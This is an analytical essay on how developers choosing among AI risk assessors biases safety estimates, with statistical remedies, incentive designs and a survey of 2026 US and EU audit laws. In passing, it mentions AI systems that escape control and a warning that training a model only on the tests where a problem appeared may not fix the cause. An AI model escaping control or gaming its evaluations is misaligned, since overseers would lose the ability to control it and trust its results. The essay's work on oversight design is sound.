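Repeating the test reduces the bias more when a different assessor does it. In an earlier example, five assessors had lasting biases that averaged zero but varied as much as their noise, and the lowest report was typically 0.15% when the true risk was 1%. If the assessor with the lowest report tests again, the new figure is typically 0.39%, because the assessor's leniency remains even though the noise is new. If the decision-maker instead picks another assessor at random from many, the new figure is typically 1%.

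Fresh tests for rare failures require many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails dangerously in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 new attempts without a dangerous failure. The developer also has to replace the test questions after using them to choose or repair a model. Bastani and Bastani write that when an analyst relies on statistical models both to choose a policy and to evaluate it, the best way to split the data requires four separate samples.

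After a model has been repaired, testing it on new questions of the same kind may not be enough either. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the cause. He wanted evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

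### When to lean towards the pessimistic assessment

Decision-makers can also choose a rule that depends less on a single low report. With five independent assessors, a σ of half an order of magnitude and a true risk of 1%, the reports, from lowest to highest, are typically 0.26%, 0.57%, 1%, 1.8% and 3.8%. Under a fixed risk limit, acting on the second-lowest report means that at least two of the five assessors must put the risk below the limit, and acting on the highest gives every assessor a veto.

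Which report the developer should act on depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is k times as bad as withholding a safe one. The developer then minimises its expected loss by releasing only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1/(1+k), or 5% if k is 19. The more uncertain the risk, the further the mean of the reports must be below the limit.

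Acting on a report above the mean adds a margin of this kind. The table shows the value of k for which that margin would be right on average, assuming five equally good assessors and no strong prior.

| Report the decision-maker acts on | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of five | 210 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Second-highest | 6.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Acting on the lowest of five independent reports would make sense only if withholding a safe model were about 210 times as bad as releasing an unsafe one. Few people would defend that ratio for a dangerous model, though it could be lower or higher for a system that saves lives. Withholding a model deprives people of its benefits, but a delay can end, unlike harm that can't be undone.

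Acting on the highest report replaces one bias with another. The highest of five reports is too high by a factor of 3.8, just as the lowest is too low by the same factor. Underestimating a risk can do more harm than overestimating it, which justifies a cautious decision but not a distorted estimate, since somebody may later use the same figure to compare two systems or to decide which danger to study first.

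Relying on the highest report is also a poor way to be cautious. As the table shows, it allows for a large difference in costs when the assessors are independent, and so collectively know the most, but for hardly any when they share most of their errors. Adding assessors raises the highest report, so a developer required to act on it would have a reason to seek as few assessments as possible.

A better approach is to estimate the risk with the mean and then add an explicit margin. With a limit of 1%, k at 19 and σ at half an order of magnitude, a developer with a single assessment should release only if the estimate is below 0.15%. With five assessments, the threshold for the mean rises to 0.23% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.43% if they are independent. Under this rule, more and better evidence makes it easier to release a safe model.

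Some caution is right even if a developer has no fixed limit on risk. If it weighs a model's benefits against the probability of harm times the damage, it should use the ordinary average of the risks it considers possible, which is higher than their geometric mean. If five reports have a geometric mean of 1% and a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary average of those possible risks is about 1.5%.

### Who picks and pays the assessors

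Statistical corrections assume that assessors report what they believe. Assessors who compete for the developer's business have an incentive to understate the risk, so reducing the bias then requires changing how they are chosen and paid.

A regulator or another third party could assign assessors at random, so that a lenient assessor would get no more work than a strict one. Even a single assigned assessor, if unbiased, gives an estimate free of the winner's curse, because the developer has no other assessments to choose from. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that a package including random assignment reduces false reports. The main weakness is that assessors have to be drawn from within a speciality, so that a specialist in biological weapons isn't sent to assess a hacking risk, and each speciality may have only two or three qualified teams.

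Assessors paid from a common pool don't have to fear losing a client's fees. All developers would pay into the pool, and whoever did the work would be paid from it. Illinois will charge large developers a shared fee under its new AI law, but only to cover the state's administrative costs, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could still deny an unwelcome assessor access to its next model, so a common pool works best when assessors are also assigned. Assessors' fees must also be high enough to cover a proper assessment, or the work will be less thorough no matter who pays.

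### Registration and publication

With registration, the developer tells a public registry about each assessment before it starts, as researchers do for clinical trials. Readers then know how many results to expect. In an earlier example, 24% of the single favourable reports that buyers saw came from developers that had hidden a second, unfavourable report. With a registry, buyers could tell these developers, whose models had an expected risk of 6%, from those that had stopped at one report, whose models had an expected risk of 3.6%.

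A developer should also register, before seeing the reports, how it will combine them. If it sees five reports and then uses the lower of their mean and median, its estimate will typically be about 13% too low.

The hard part of registration is deciding what counts as an assessment, because developers run thousands of informal tests and registering them all would be impractical. A simpler rule would bar developers from citing unregistered tests as evidence that a model is safe. Developers could still use private tests to learn which registered tests their models would pass, so this rule would reduce assessor shopping but not end it.

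No existing AI rule seems to include such a registry. The closest proposal is in Germer's (2026) *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, which argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

Publishing every report lets readers average the estimates themselves, and registration lets them check that none is missing. But a full report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and developers will want to remove trade secrets. One compromise would be to publish every assessor's risk estimate and withhold only the technical details. Assessors may also soften reports they know will become public to keep a developer's goodwill, so they still need to be independent even if every report is published.

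### What the law requires

By December 2026 several American states had passed laws on frontier AI, but their rules on outside assessment were mostly weak or not yet in force.

| Rule | Status | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit required; developers must disclose how they use outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
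| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in January 2028 | Yearly audit by a financially independent auditor |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; auditor registry due by January 2029 | Standards and registration for auditors |
| US voluntary framework | Ordered in June 2026; details not public | Voluntary government review of new models |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress since July 2026 | Independent audits, with standards for auditors |

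California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a frontier model. The report must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe the role of any third-party evaluators, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An earlier version of the bill also required yearly outside audits, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had postponed until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Neither California nor New York kept an audit requirement in its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

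Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that, without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It adds that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could admit to doing almost nothing about these risks and still comply.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A developer that picked the most favourable of several assessors could apparently meet this requirement by describing only the one it picked.

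Illinois goes furthest. According to Latham & Watkins, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, so an auditor could find full compliance at a company whose risk estimates are far too low.

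California's two newer laws concern auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other sets up a registry and, from January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These audits, too, concern compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

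The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessments for certain high-risk systems, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

Under the American voluntary framework, the government reviews the models, so a developer can't choose a more lenient reviewer, but it can decline to take part. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what happens when the government's assessment conflicts with the developer's.

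The FRONTIER Act would set national standards for audits and place extra requirements on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also have to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI industry, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. That would help detect the kind of catering that the credit rating agencies practised. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

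### Anthropic's draft bill

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

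To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would not defer to the evaluator or the department. One alarming assessment would therefore be unlikely to stop a release, but the developer could still use a favourable one to help defend the release.

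Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the draft bill for letting evaluators certify themselves and never allowing the department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Competition for clients put similar pressure on credit rating agencies to be lenient. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that escape control.

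Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some other criticisms. A spokesperson had earlier said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It is unclear from these replies whether evaluators would need a licence under a revised bill.

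Licensing assessors would only partly reduce the bias. In an earlier example, four assessors were unbiased and a fifth was half an order of magnitude too optimistic, so the lowest report on a 1% risk was typically 0.18%. If licensing excluded the fifth assessor, the typical lowest report would rise to 0.31%. No licensing standard can remove the remaining error, because it comes from choosing the lowest of four unbiased reports.

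### The case for leaving the choice to developers

Developers have good reasons for wanting to choose their own assessors. They know their models best and can tell which dangers need a specialist. They also have data that outsiders lack, such as the recent private conversations that made OpenAI's forecasts more accurate. A developer's own team can also be stricter than outsiders, as when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability more severely than an outside firm did.

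Qualified assessors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to leave few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack formal auditing experience or enough independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still very difficult. If an assessor assigned by lot is poorly qualified, the noise they add could outweigh the bias that random assignment removes.

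Speed also matters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a yearly audit can't cover each release. A regulator that took months to appoint an assessor would delay every model, including the safe ones. A standing panel of assessors with access to models during development would avoid most of this delay.

These arguments support letting developers help choose the assessor, but not letting them choose which result to use. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, accepts that OpenAI was probably right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to leaving such decisions to a company that has strong financial reasons to release and rivals that may be less careful. Barez, who also wants independent oversight, warns that companies could capture the outside evaluators. If that happened, the evaluators' formal independence would change little.

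A regulator could give developers some say in who assesses their systems without letting them choose the assessor outright. Suppose five qualified assessors have lasting biases that average zero and have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, and the developer knows who is lenient. If the developer chooses freely, the risk estimate will typically be too low by a factor of 3.8. If it nominates three assessors and a lottery picks one of them, the factor falls to 1.9. If it may only strike one name before the lottery, the factor is 1.4, and it can still exclude an assessor it considers unqualified.
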